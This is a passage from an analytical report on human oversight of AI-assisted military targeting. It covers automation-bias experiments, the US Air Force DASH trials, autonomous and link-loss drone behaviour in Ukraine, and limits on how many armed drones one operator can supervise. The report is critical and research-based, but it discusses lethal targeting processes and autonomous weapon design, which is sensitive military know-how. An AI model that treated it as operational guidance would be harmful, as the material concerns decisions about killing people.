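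If the commander has a low tolerance for risk, the controller might send the gray pickup, with its score of 91 percent, to an analyst for inspection. If the commander's troops are under fire, the controller might skip that inspection and go straight to selecting a weapon, with a person looking at the truck only before the strike.

The approach is reasonable in principle, since a tank in an empty desert deserves less scrutiny than a car in a town, but its inputs are the weak point. The paper acknowledges that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images, yet the Air Force program that was confidently wrong would still have passed easily. A detector could also have given the large building at Minab a high score, whatever its use. And a commander's tolerance for risk tends to rise under pressure, so the controller would remove checks when tired people are most likely to need them.

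The proposal relies heavily on the final human review to make up for the steps people skip earlier. But the final reviewer may assume that analysts have already inspected the target. To prevent that, the screen would have to show which steps no person had verified. Adding the age of the evidence and the number of independent sources to the controller's rules would also help, so that an old record with a single source always went to an analyst.

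Lowrance and his colleagues designed their system to target tanks and launchers in a large-scale war. They contrast this with the past two decades of operations against individuals, in which a target could take weeks or months to develop. Most special operations targeting still resembles those operations against individuals, where the case for skipping an inspection is much weaker.

### How to recognize a formality

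Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, has warned that approving targets could become "a mere formality" as people rely on the machine's recommendations, Klare reports. The officers involved may not notice that this has happened, but three things in their command's records would show it.

A reviewer who never refuses a target may be letting bad ones through. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of the targets that reach a reviewer are bad. A batch of 100 then has about a 13 percent chance of containing no bad targets, so a reviewer who approves all 100 may simply have had a good batch. For 1,000 targets the chance is about one in 600 million, so a reviewer who approved them all would almost certainly have approved bad ones. The real share may be lower because earlier steps may have removed most of the bad targets, so an investigator should count refusals and requests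 for more evidence at every step. The investigator should also check what happened to the refused targets, because the refusals had little effect if the targets came back unchanged and another officer approved them.

Another problem is that reviewers can't reach the sources. An officer who sees only a label, a score and a summary can check whether they agree, but they will agree if software derived all three from the same record. The officer needs to be able to open the image, see its date and find out who made the identification. Many people in a secret operation won't have clearance for every source, particularly when a partner force supplied the target's name, but somebody with the authority to refuse the strike should have it. A system that runs the whole process on one display can also log what each reviewer opened. If the logs show that nobody opened anything beyond the summary page,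 the command can't claim that its reviewers examined the evidence.

The last is that reviewers don't have time to get a question answered. A reviewer may have ten minutes and a good reason for doubt, but the analyst who could resolve it may be asleep, at another agency or cut off by radio jamming. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note could have answered a question about the Minab building in a sentence. An investigator can check whether commanders postponed any strikes to wait for an answer, and compare how long answers usually took with how long reviewers had.

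## How often people catch the machine's mistakes

A reviewer with the sources, time and authority to refuse a target can still approve a bad one because the software recommended it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment. Since 2022, researchers have tested how people respond to machine advice in several simulated military tasks. The participants were students, online volunteers, cadets and, in the US Air Force's trials, serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post, but none were special operators.

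### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. The researchers asked 135 undergraduates to imagine sending a drone to 12 places, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies. Beforehand, they showed the students pictures of children and of drone strike damage so that they would take the task seriously. At each place, the students saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and the student answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

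The robot disagreed at random half the time, whether or not the student was right. The students' first answers were correct in 72 percent of trials, so roughly 72 percent of the robot's objections must have been wrong. The students still changed their identification after 58 percent of the objections, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 54 percent. In a second experiment, 423 American adults online changed their answers after 67 percent of the objections, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing.

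The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, a machine that answered only in a text box changed people's minds 65 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for an animated humanoid. People changed their answers more often if they thought the robot was intelligent or were unsure of their first answer. They were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally".

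However, the experiment didn't really test how well people check a machine's answers, because the symbol was gone by the time the robot objected and the participants had only an uncertain memory to compare with its opinion. They never learned which answers had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. It had told them that it could make mistakes but was programmed to process such images, so deferring to it wasn't foolish. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures, though the participants were in a similar position to an officer who sees a label and a summary but can't open the source. They had unlimited time to answer and full authority to refuse, but no further information to help them decide.

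### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people a task they could check for themselves. The survey ran in 2022, appeared in a journal in 2024, and covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants compared an airplane's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they played ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden airplane. In most rounds an adviser then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

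People in the survey changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With an AI adviser, those who knew least about AI changed about 20 percent of their answers, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those who knew most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't show that the middle group made more mistakes. The survey also compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. Without these limits, the result would be worrying for a military that gives its staff only a short introduction to AI.

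The same survey suggests that some "automation bias" is just a willingness to take advice. People followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI. They preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in testing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the 2022 survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent.

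Those figures appear to cover every easier trial with AI advice, including those where the advice was right or the person already agreed with it, so they don't measure how often people caught errors. (With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 such trials, and the paper counts 516.) The paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time has the same problem, because many participants were probably right from the start and had nothing to change.

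When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, according to a separate calculation in the paper. But wrong advice can only mislead someone who began with the right answer. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two options. If both groups did as well in the easier timed rounds, the results when the AI was wrong would be roughly as follows.

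| When the AI was wrong | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The person was right and kept the answer | 69% | 34% |
| The person was right and switched to the AI's wrong answer | 8% | 18% |
| The person had already made the same mistake as the AI | 23% | 48% |

On this estimate, cadets who began with the right answer kept it about nine times in ten, and members of the public about two times in three. Cadets more often missed the AI's mistakes because they had made the same ones themselves than because they gave in to it, so they had no disagreement to prompt a second look. A reviewer's skill at the task may therefore matter at least as much as their attitude toward AI.

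The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey three years later than the public, by which time far more people had used AI chatbots. They were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

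### Three months with the same adviser

People in these experiments were new to their adviser, whereas a military team may use the same software for months. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets spend three months in a simulated command center with either a robot or a human assistant. The assistant helped them analyze threats and validate targets. The cadets then faced an invented wartime dilemma with five options, in which protecting more civilians meant losing more soldiers and more lives overall.

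When the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets moved toward that choice. The proportion was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (49 percent) or a human (48 percent). The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 moved again.

The dilemma had no correct answer, so this experiment can't show whether the cadets would have caught a factual mistake. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. Still, three months of familiarity didn't make them immune to advice. Several cadets with the robot wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, but as a group they changed their minds as often as those with a human assistant.

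### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025, the US Air Force held three rounds of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and an Air Force team built planning software in a week or two, and professional battle managers tried it in simulated combat.

In the first round, held in April, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario without the new software and then a similar one with it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision took one-seventh of the time with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. Since the assisted scenario always came second, practice may explain some of the improvement.

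In the second round, the task was to choose a weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without it, with accuracy again similar to that of humans. Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the trials, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the options weren't always fully viable. He gave the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, and he expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future to catch such mistakes.

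Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, only 70 percent of a program's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and a person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000. In practice, people would look only at the few options the software ranked highest, so they would depend on the ranking.

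AI did best in the third round, in September. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and only 48 percent of these were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best program's plans were viable, according to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This is good evidence for letting software draft plans. But the simulation didn't fully include weather, the factor behind Claude's example, so staff had to add its effects by hand.

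None of these official accounts includes the number of bad options the battle managers caught. They compare people with software on speed and quality, with no mention of deliberately planted mistakes. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager in the third round, said she was skeptical at first but came to trust the software after seeing that some of its answers were "about 80% solutions". That is a sensible reaction to a useful first draft, but it doesn't show whether she would have noticed a draft that looked finished and was wrong.

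Researchers know even less about how well people catch mistakes in advice from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Studies such as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) test how the models behave in military decisions, not whether an officer notices their mistakes. A false statement in a fluent summary may be harder to spot than a box drawn around the wrong truck in an image, because the summary can give plausible reasons to believe it.

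### Why people miss mistakes

When a reviewer approves a bad recommendation, investigators may blame trust in the machine, haste or lack of skill. Each cause requires a different remedy and a different kind of test.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | The reviewer accepts a wrong answer that they could have checked | Give checkable wrong advice, and compare it with the same advice from a person |
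| Undertrust | The reviewer rejects good advice and keeps a wrong answer | Give correct advice to people who began with a wrong answer |
| Time pressure | The reviewer would have found the mistake but ran out of time | Give the same cases with more time and change nothing else |
| Loss of skill | The reviewer can no longer do the task without the software | Test people without the software before and after months of using it |

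The evidence for overtrust is fairly good, although the comparisons with human advisers suggest that people may trust a confident colleague just as readily. The aircraft experiments measured only one form of overtrust, following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design couldn't detect the other form, failing to act because the software gives no warning. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected the software to flag outdated intelligence.

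Trusting a machine too little can also get people killed. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. The War Zone mentions a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. In a less dangerous setting, *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reports that 57 computer science students tended to disagree with advice about cyber threats when it came from AI. A command that simply told its staff to be suspicious of software might therefore replace mistakes caused by too much trust with mistakes caused by too little.

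None of these experiments isolates the effect of time pressure, the most obvious possible reason for people to miss the machine's mistakes in a fast campaign. Horowitz and Kahn seem to have shortened the time and hidden more of the airplane in the same rounds, so the two effects can't be separated. In the drone experiment, people reversed correct answers even though nobody was hurrying them.

Loss of skill has the least evidence. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes people who worked with a biased AI and kept making its kind of mistake after the researchers took it away. They had apparently learned the mistake from the AI. The researchers doubt that they had lost skill, because people regaining a skill should have improved from one trial to the next, and these people didn't. If analysts can learn errors in this way, someone who has spent months with a flawed program may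 not be an independent check on it, even when working without it.

### What helps

The best-tested remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, where 66 percent of those who judged before seeing its advice were correct, compared with 37 percent of those who saw it first.

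Most of the benefit then disappeared. After the first group saw the wrong advice and could revise their answers, only 43 percent were correct, compared with 34 percent in the other group at the equivalent step. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Deciding first also had a drawback. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63 percent of those who had seen its advice judged both correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who hadn't.

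A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, confirmed the initial benefit. When witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's advice put the likelihood of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider a medium-sized effect.

Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments also decided first, so those results already include this remedy. Maven draws its yellow box before an analyst has formed a view, and analysts who work that way may do worse than the experiments suggest. The results from Spain suggest that a command could use the method better by recording the reviewer's first answer and sending any disagreement with the software to somebody else, instead of inviting the reviewer to reconsider. Nobody in these studies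 tried that, but it would preserve the first judgment, which was more accurate when the AI was wrong.

Another possible remedy is to show how uncertain the advice is. The West Point cadets used information about how well an adviser had been tested. A general warning seems much weaker, since the robot in the drone experiment gave a warning that it could be wrong and people followed it anyway. Such a warning doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt. None of these experiments tested a display that showed the uncertainty of each recommendation.

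They didn't test planted errors or a second reviewer either, so there is no estimate of how much either remedy would help. A second reviewer would add little if both people missed the same errors. Planted errors would let a command measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes, if it used enough of them. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors might still miss up to 14 percent in the long run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent, the reviewer would have to catch 59 in a row. The planted errors would also need to resemble real ones, such as an old record with a new date, or reviewers would learn to recognize the plants.

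### How far the results apply to trained teams

The percentages from students and online volunteers shouldn't be applied directly to a special operations team. Trained analysts know their subject, learn from earlier mistakes and can ask for another source. The West Point results suggest that these differences matter. But those results are about recognizing an airplane's wings and tail, while special operations teams often have to judge whether a file proves that a particular man belongs to an armed group.

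Professional experience doesn't guarantee skepticism either. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike when they used such software in court cases. They also describe a program that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The officials probably don't know the 18 percent figure, because the program doesn't display it.

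The experiments also look too optimistic because their AI was wrong in a third to a half of cases, while a good modern program may be wrong only rarely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people missed more errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can still leave fewer mistakes overall. If a program is wrong in 30 percent of cases and people catch 60 percent of its errors, 12 percent of its recommendations are wrong and get through. If a better program is wrong in 3 percent of cases and people catch only 20 percent of its errors, 2.4 percent get through. The second arrangement is much safer, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the software.

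## Weapons that act after the human decision, and one operator with many drones

A reviewer can catch a mistake only before the weapon is launched. After that, people control the attack only through what they decided beforehand and any means they still have of stopping it. This hardly matters for a rifle bullet, which arrives in about a second, but a drone may fly for half an hour, lose its radio link and finish the attack using its onboard computer. By then, two children may have climbed into the pickup it was sent to hit. Most of the public evidence on such weapons comes from Ukraine, and most of that from conventional units.

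### What a person settles before release

The person who releases a weapon can decide up to four things: the target, the area where the weapon may act, how long it may act, and the conditions under which it must stop.

| Weapon | Target | Area and time | Stopping | What can change afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided munition sent to a location | A point on a map | A planned route and flight time | Impossible unless the weapon has a data link | Who is at that point |
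| Drone that locks on to a chosen target | One object in the camera's view | The last few hundred meters, often under a minute | The operator, if the design allows it and the link holds | Who is near the object, and whether the lock stays on it |
| Drone that continues after losing its link | Whatever a person chose before the loss | The rest of the route or attack | Only conditions that somebody programmed in advance | Anything the operator would have seen on the video |
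| Drone that searches for a type of target | A category, such as radars | A search area and a time limit, if anyone sets them | The operator if there is a link, otherwise programmed conditions | Which object the drone attacks, and who is beside it |

People had chosen the school building in Minab as a target, and the Tomahawk missiles that hit it only had to steer to its location. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, puts the school less than 100 yards from the naval base, so a much less accurate weapon might have missed it. Newer Tomahawks can switch to a different target in flight, but somebody has to notice the mistake in time, and the people who developed this target didn't know it was a school.

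A drone that locks on to its target lets a person look at the target later, while the drone is already in flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one called the Lupynis, which dozens of military units use. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which the pilot flew it toward an old car on a dirt road, selected the car and let go of the control stick when a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The drone's computer can fly the last 500 meters, which would take 18 seconds at 100 kilometers an hour.

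The lock follows an object in an image, though, and the image doesn't show why that object should be attacked. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack with another such drone, the Bumblebee, near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Reconnaissance drones had seen signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses, and jamming had brought down two ordinary drones that other pilots sent to attack. The Bumblebee's crew compared its camera picture with a digital map, confirmed the building and handed control to the software. The drone lost its link near the ground but still hit the outer wall. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone. The crew had good control over which building the drone hit, but their belief about who was inside rested on the earlier reconnaissance.

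A weapon can also lose its lock on a target. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armored vehicle and then veered into a pile of debris. On a busy street, it might have hit a bus. An investigator has to compare the object the operator selected with the object the weapon hit, because the weapon can hit the wrong object even when the operator chose correctly.

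### When the link fails

McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank after the drone's communications had failed. A person had already selected the tank, but after the failure nobody could stop the attack. If the link fails before anyone has selected a target, the drone needs some other instruction. It could turn back, land, stay on its route in case contact returns, attack a place that somebody chose before launch, or search for a target itself.

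Somebody, possibly an engineer setting the default months earlier, picks one of these responses before takeoff, and that choice can determine whether the drone attacks anyone. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 ruled out the most dangerous response by requiring designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select new targets by themselves after losing communications. Under the current directive, an autonomous weapon that can't finish its attack as intended must either stop or ask the operator for input, so a drone that can't ask because it is jammed must be able to stop by itself.

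Limiting how long a drone can continue an attack after losing its link would help, but the right limit depends on the target. In two minutes, a bunker does not move, a person on foot can walk about 170 meters, and a car at 50 kilometers an hour can travel 1.7 kilometers. With a limit that is reasonable for a bunker, a drone could fly to a place the car has left, where someone else may be standing.

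### What is established about Spider's Web

Spider's Web is the best-known special operations drone attack and the source of many claims about AI. On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian bombers and other military aircraft at four air bases. The service's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said that drone operators from its Special Operations Centre "A" carried out the attack from a control point, according to the service's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, according to Newswav's *Kyiv releases new drone footage of Operation 'Spiderweb' as more details emerge*.

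The claims about AI come from the Security Service of Ukraine's own statement, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, which Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web* (2025) covered on June 4. According to the statement, some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route "using AI", and their warheads then activated automatically at the target. The service did not say that any drone chose which aircraft to attack.

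The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web may have used very little AI. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), they could continue without a signal because they ran ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. An autopilot can follow a stored route without recognizing anything it flies over.

Outside analysts have looked for more advanced uses of AI but found no proof. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* infers that AI probably helped with targeting, partly from reports that Ukrainian planners studied examples of the same aircraft in museums. But it notes that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes. Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) thinks image recognition may have guided some drones at the end of their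 flight, but says there is no direct evidence of this.

The public record therefore supports remote piloting and, according to the service, pre-planned routes for some drones that lost contact. The service's account deserves a little caution because it counted 41 aircraft hit, while the open-source estimates that CEPA cites put the number destroyed or damaged at 22 or more. Spider's Web was also an easy case for continuing without a link, because a bomber parked on an air base is large, plainly military and seldom moves without warning. A drone that loses contact while following a man through a town has none of these advantages.

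### Searching for a type of target

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone to the station. On the final approach, software trained to recognize propane tanks selected the target. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

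Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone acted alone. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. Its computer held pictures of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of objects it would attack. This evidence comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage the New York Times photographed came from two other drones. The evidence is still fairly strong, because an operator can't radio commands to a drone without an antenna.

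Meduza calls the drone fully autonomous, while McAuliffe calls the attack partly autonomous because people chose the general area. This disagreement matters more for classifying the weapon than for explaining the deaths. People decided to attack a gas station in a city, and they sent a drone that nobody could call back, even if someone was standing there. According to the published account, the drone hit the wrong place because it couldn't fly around a building, so the software's choice of a tank didn't cause the deaths. An explosion at the tanks might have killed more people.

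Letting a weapon search for a type of object is easiest to justify when nearly everything of that type in the search area is a lawful target. That may be true of air defense radars, which Israel's Harpy drone seeks, but it isn't true of propane tanks or pickups. The problem is worse for special operations forces, because no type of object distinguishes a bomb maker from his neighbors.

A larger search area also gives the software more chances to make a false identification. Suppose it makes an average of one for every ten square kilometers it searches. It would then average about 0.3 within one kilometer of a chosen point and about eight within five kilometers. Navigation errors can also move the search away from the intended place. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometers by itself could develop a fault and endanger friendly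 troops or civilians. A navigation error of 1 percent of that distance would put the drone two kilometers off.

Such weapons still appear to be uncommon. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically use AI for single functions, such as recognition or navigation, and don't find, select and attack targets by themselves. But according to McAuliffe, Russia has used a drone, the V2U, that selects its own targets, and late 2025 versions had no equipment for outside communication. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that choose their own targets.

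### Why Ukrainian developers keep a person choosing targets

The Fourth Law says that humans select its drones' targets. Aero Center also leaves the final decision to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because of camouflage, which suggests a practical reason for keeping an operator involved. The Institute for the Study of War's findings about the Lancet-3 are consistent with his estimate, since footage suggested that the drone could hit some artillery and rocket launchers but did not show it going after camouflaged targets.

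Other Ukrainians are more impressed. A user quoted by Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda said that AI can detect a target from a kilometer away and put a box around it when the pilot may not see it. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports the ministry's claim that a neural network in its mid-range drones can tell real Russian equipment from decoys. These accounts don't necessarily contradict Matviyuk's. Software may be better than a tired pilot at noticing a distant truck on an open road and worse at finding one under a net. But the ministry was describing its own weapons, and neither account gives a measured success rate.

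If a military keeps a person involved only because the software misses targets, that reason will weaken as the software improves. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR it was "not unthinkable" that drones would someday decide for themselves whether to designate a target. Having a person look for missed targets also does little to protect civilians. A program could find every hidden tank and still occasionally attack a tractor, and catching that mistake requires a person to approve each target, whether a person or the software found it.

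It will also have to define approval. In Ukrainian trials described by the Ukrainian news outlet prm.ua, drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometers, detect a moving, lightly armored target by themselves from at least 500 meters away, lock on and hit it. The operator gave up control after the lock. The outlet adds that a human always makes the final decision to use a weapon. In combat, that could mean that a person approves the particular vehicle after the software detects it, or only that a person decides to send the drone after vehicles of that kind, in which case the drone could attack a vehicle that nobody has looked at.

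### How many drones one person can supervise

Software that flies a drone also makes it possible for one person to run several. Computer scientists who study robots have a simple formula for the limit, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call *fan-out*:

drones per operator = (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time each drone needs) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to four others for 30 seconds each before returning to the first. One operator can therefore handle at most 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five, drones.

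If the operator also has to spend 60 seconds on each visit checking a target's identification, each drone needs 90 seconds, and the operator can run only two (120 ÷ 90 + 1 ≈ 2.3). To run five and keep the check, each drone would have to operate alone for six minutes. Skipping the check is an easier way to keep all five. Whoever sets the number of drones per operator therefore also limits, perhaps without noticing, how long anyone can look at a target.

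Even these numbers are too high for real use, because they leave the operator no idle time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, an operator who makes the check can run only one drone in the original example, because two would take up 86 percent of the operator's time.

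| Time alone | Attention per visit | Limit from the formula | Limit if the operator is busy at most 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 30 seconds, no check | 5 | 3 |
| 120 seconds | 90 seconds, with check | 2 | 1 |
| 360 seconds | 90 seconds, with check | 5 | 3 |

Drones also have to wait when the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation in which each operator supervised four highly automated drones attacking air defenses. When they included the waits, the formula's estimate of how many drones an operator could handle fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. It fell by 36 percent even when the software managed nearly everything and the operator stepped in only for exceptions. That arrangement is close to having a human on the loop, and it depends on the operator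 noticing the exceptions.

How many drones one operator can run also depends on how much the operator trusts them. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common models overestimate how many robots a person can run, and that the number falls further as the operator's estimate moves away from the robot's real ability. In the example, an operator who returned to each drone after 60 seconds, although it could manage alone for 120, could run three drones instead of five.

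However, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* simulated robots surveying an area and found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. But a survey robot that waits for attention mostly just covers less ground, whereas the target may leave or a civilian may arrive while an armed drone waits for someone to check the target. Large teams therefore seem better suited to reconnaissance than to strikes.

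The formula also spaces the operator's visits evenly, but drones sent to the same place may all find something at once. If five drones present targets at the same time and each check takes 60 seconds, the last target waits four minutes. In that time, a car moving at 50 kilometers an hour would travel more than three kilometers.

Večernji list's *Budućnost ratovanja*, a Croatian newspaper article, describes Fedorov's vision of 1,000 operators running 100,000 or more small attack drones, or at least 100 each. If each of 100 drones needed 90 seconds of attention in turn, it would then have to operate unattended for almost two and a half hours while the operator attended to the other 99. If the drones could operate unattended for only 20 minutes, each would get about 12 seconds of attention at a time. Either the drones would have to present very few targets for approval, or people would have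 to stop checking individual targets and choose only the areas and types of target.

### The argument over close combat

Ray Ramos, the former platoon leader whose men fired on the wrong location in Khowst, thinks that would be a serious mistake in ground fighting. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. A street in a war is full of rubble, burned-out vehicles, frightened civilians and enemies hiding among them. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or about to shoot. Soldiers try to judge people's intent from their behavior and the situation, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

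Ramos doesn't expect more data or computing power to solve this, because he thinks AI computes but doesn't judge. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman similarly told UNN that the AI in a drone compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand a situation the way an operator does.

The examples are persuasive, but they don't establish that machines can never do better. Soldiers also often misjudge a figure in a window, especially after 20 hours of fighting. Knowing that computing differs from judging doesn't settle which makes fewer mistakes. A fair comparison would put soldiers and software in the same streets and count each side's wrong shots and missed threats. No such comparison appears to be public, so the case for letting software choose whom to shoot in close combat has so far rested mostly on hope. Even if software made fewer mistakes, it would still be unclear who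 was responsible for them.

Ramos makes a stronger point about missing information. A camera can't show why the child is crouching, and better image recognition won't change that. A soldier can shout, wait, move to another window or ask a local partner. A robot could do some of this if people built it to, but a drone in the last seconds of an attack can't.

Supporters of more autonomy point first to jamming, and the Borysivka attack is good evidence for them, since two remotely piloted drones failed there and one with its own guidance got through. But the crew chose the building while the link still worked, so the attack supports letting a drone guide itself after a human decision, not letting it select the target. Drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable are another answer to jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies turned to making more of them after having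 trouble developing drones with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025. Jammers don't affect the cable, and the operator stays in contact until the end of the flight, though the cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly. Beyond the cable's reach, if jamming prevents anyone from seeing the target, a commander has to choose between an automatic search and no attack.

Azhnyuk's main argument is speed. He told NPR that enemy systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or even days, and that a side that refuses to use AI to make decisions in its own defense will lose. He is probably right about shooting down incoming drones. The argument is much weaker for attacks on people, because most of that time is spent identifying the target, and faster computing doesn't provide the missing information.

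The risk to troops is a better reason to use robots than to let robots choose targets. In Ukraine, Oleksandr Yabchanka's units began using machine guns on ground robots in 2024. According to a photo caption published with *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026), the gunner controls the weapon with a tablet from a protected position, sometimes hundreds of meters away. The gunner is much safer and still decides when to fire. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) cautions that uncrewed systems reduce the risk to their operators but don't eliminate it. For example, the men believed to be in the warehouse at Borysivka were drone operators.

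Distance also weakens the argument from speed. A soldier who sees a figure in a window may shoot early because waiting could be fatal. If the figure is aiming at a robot, waiting may endanger only the robot, so its operator can look for longer. The operator loses that extra time when the robot is protecting soldiers in the same street, as a special operations team's robot often would be. The team may then have good reason to let software warn them or aim the gun, but the figure could still be a civilian hanging laundry.

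## Doctrine, training and testing

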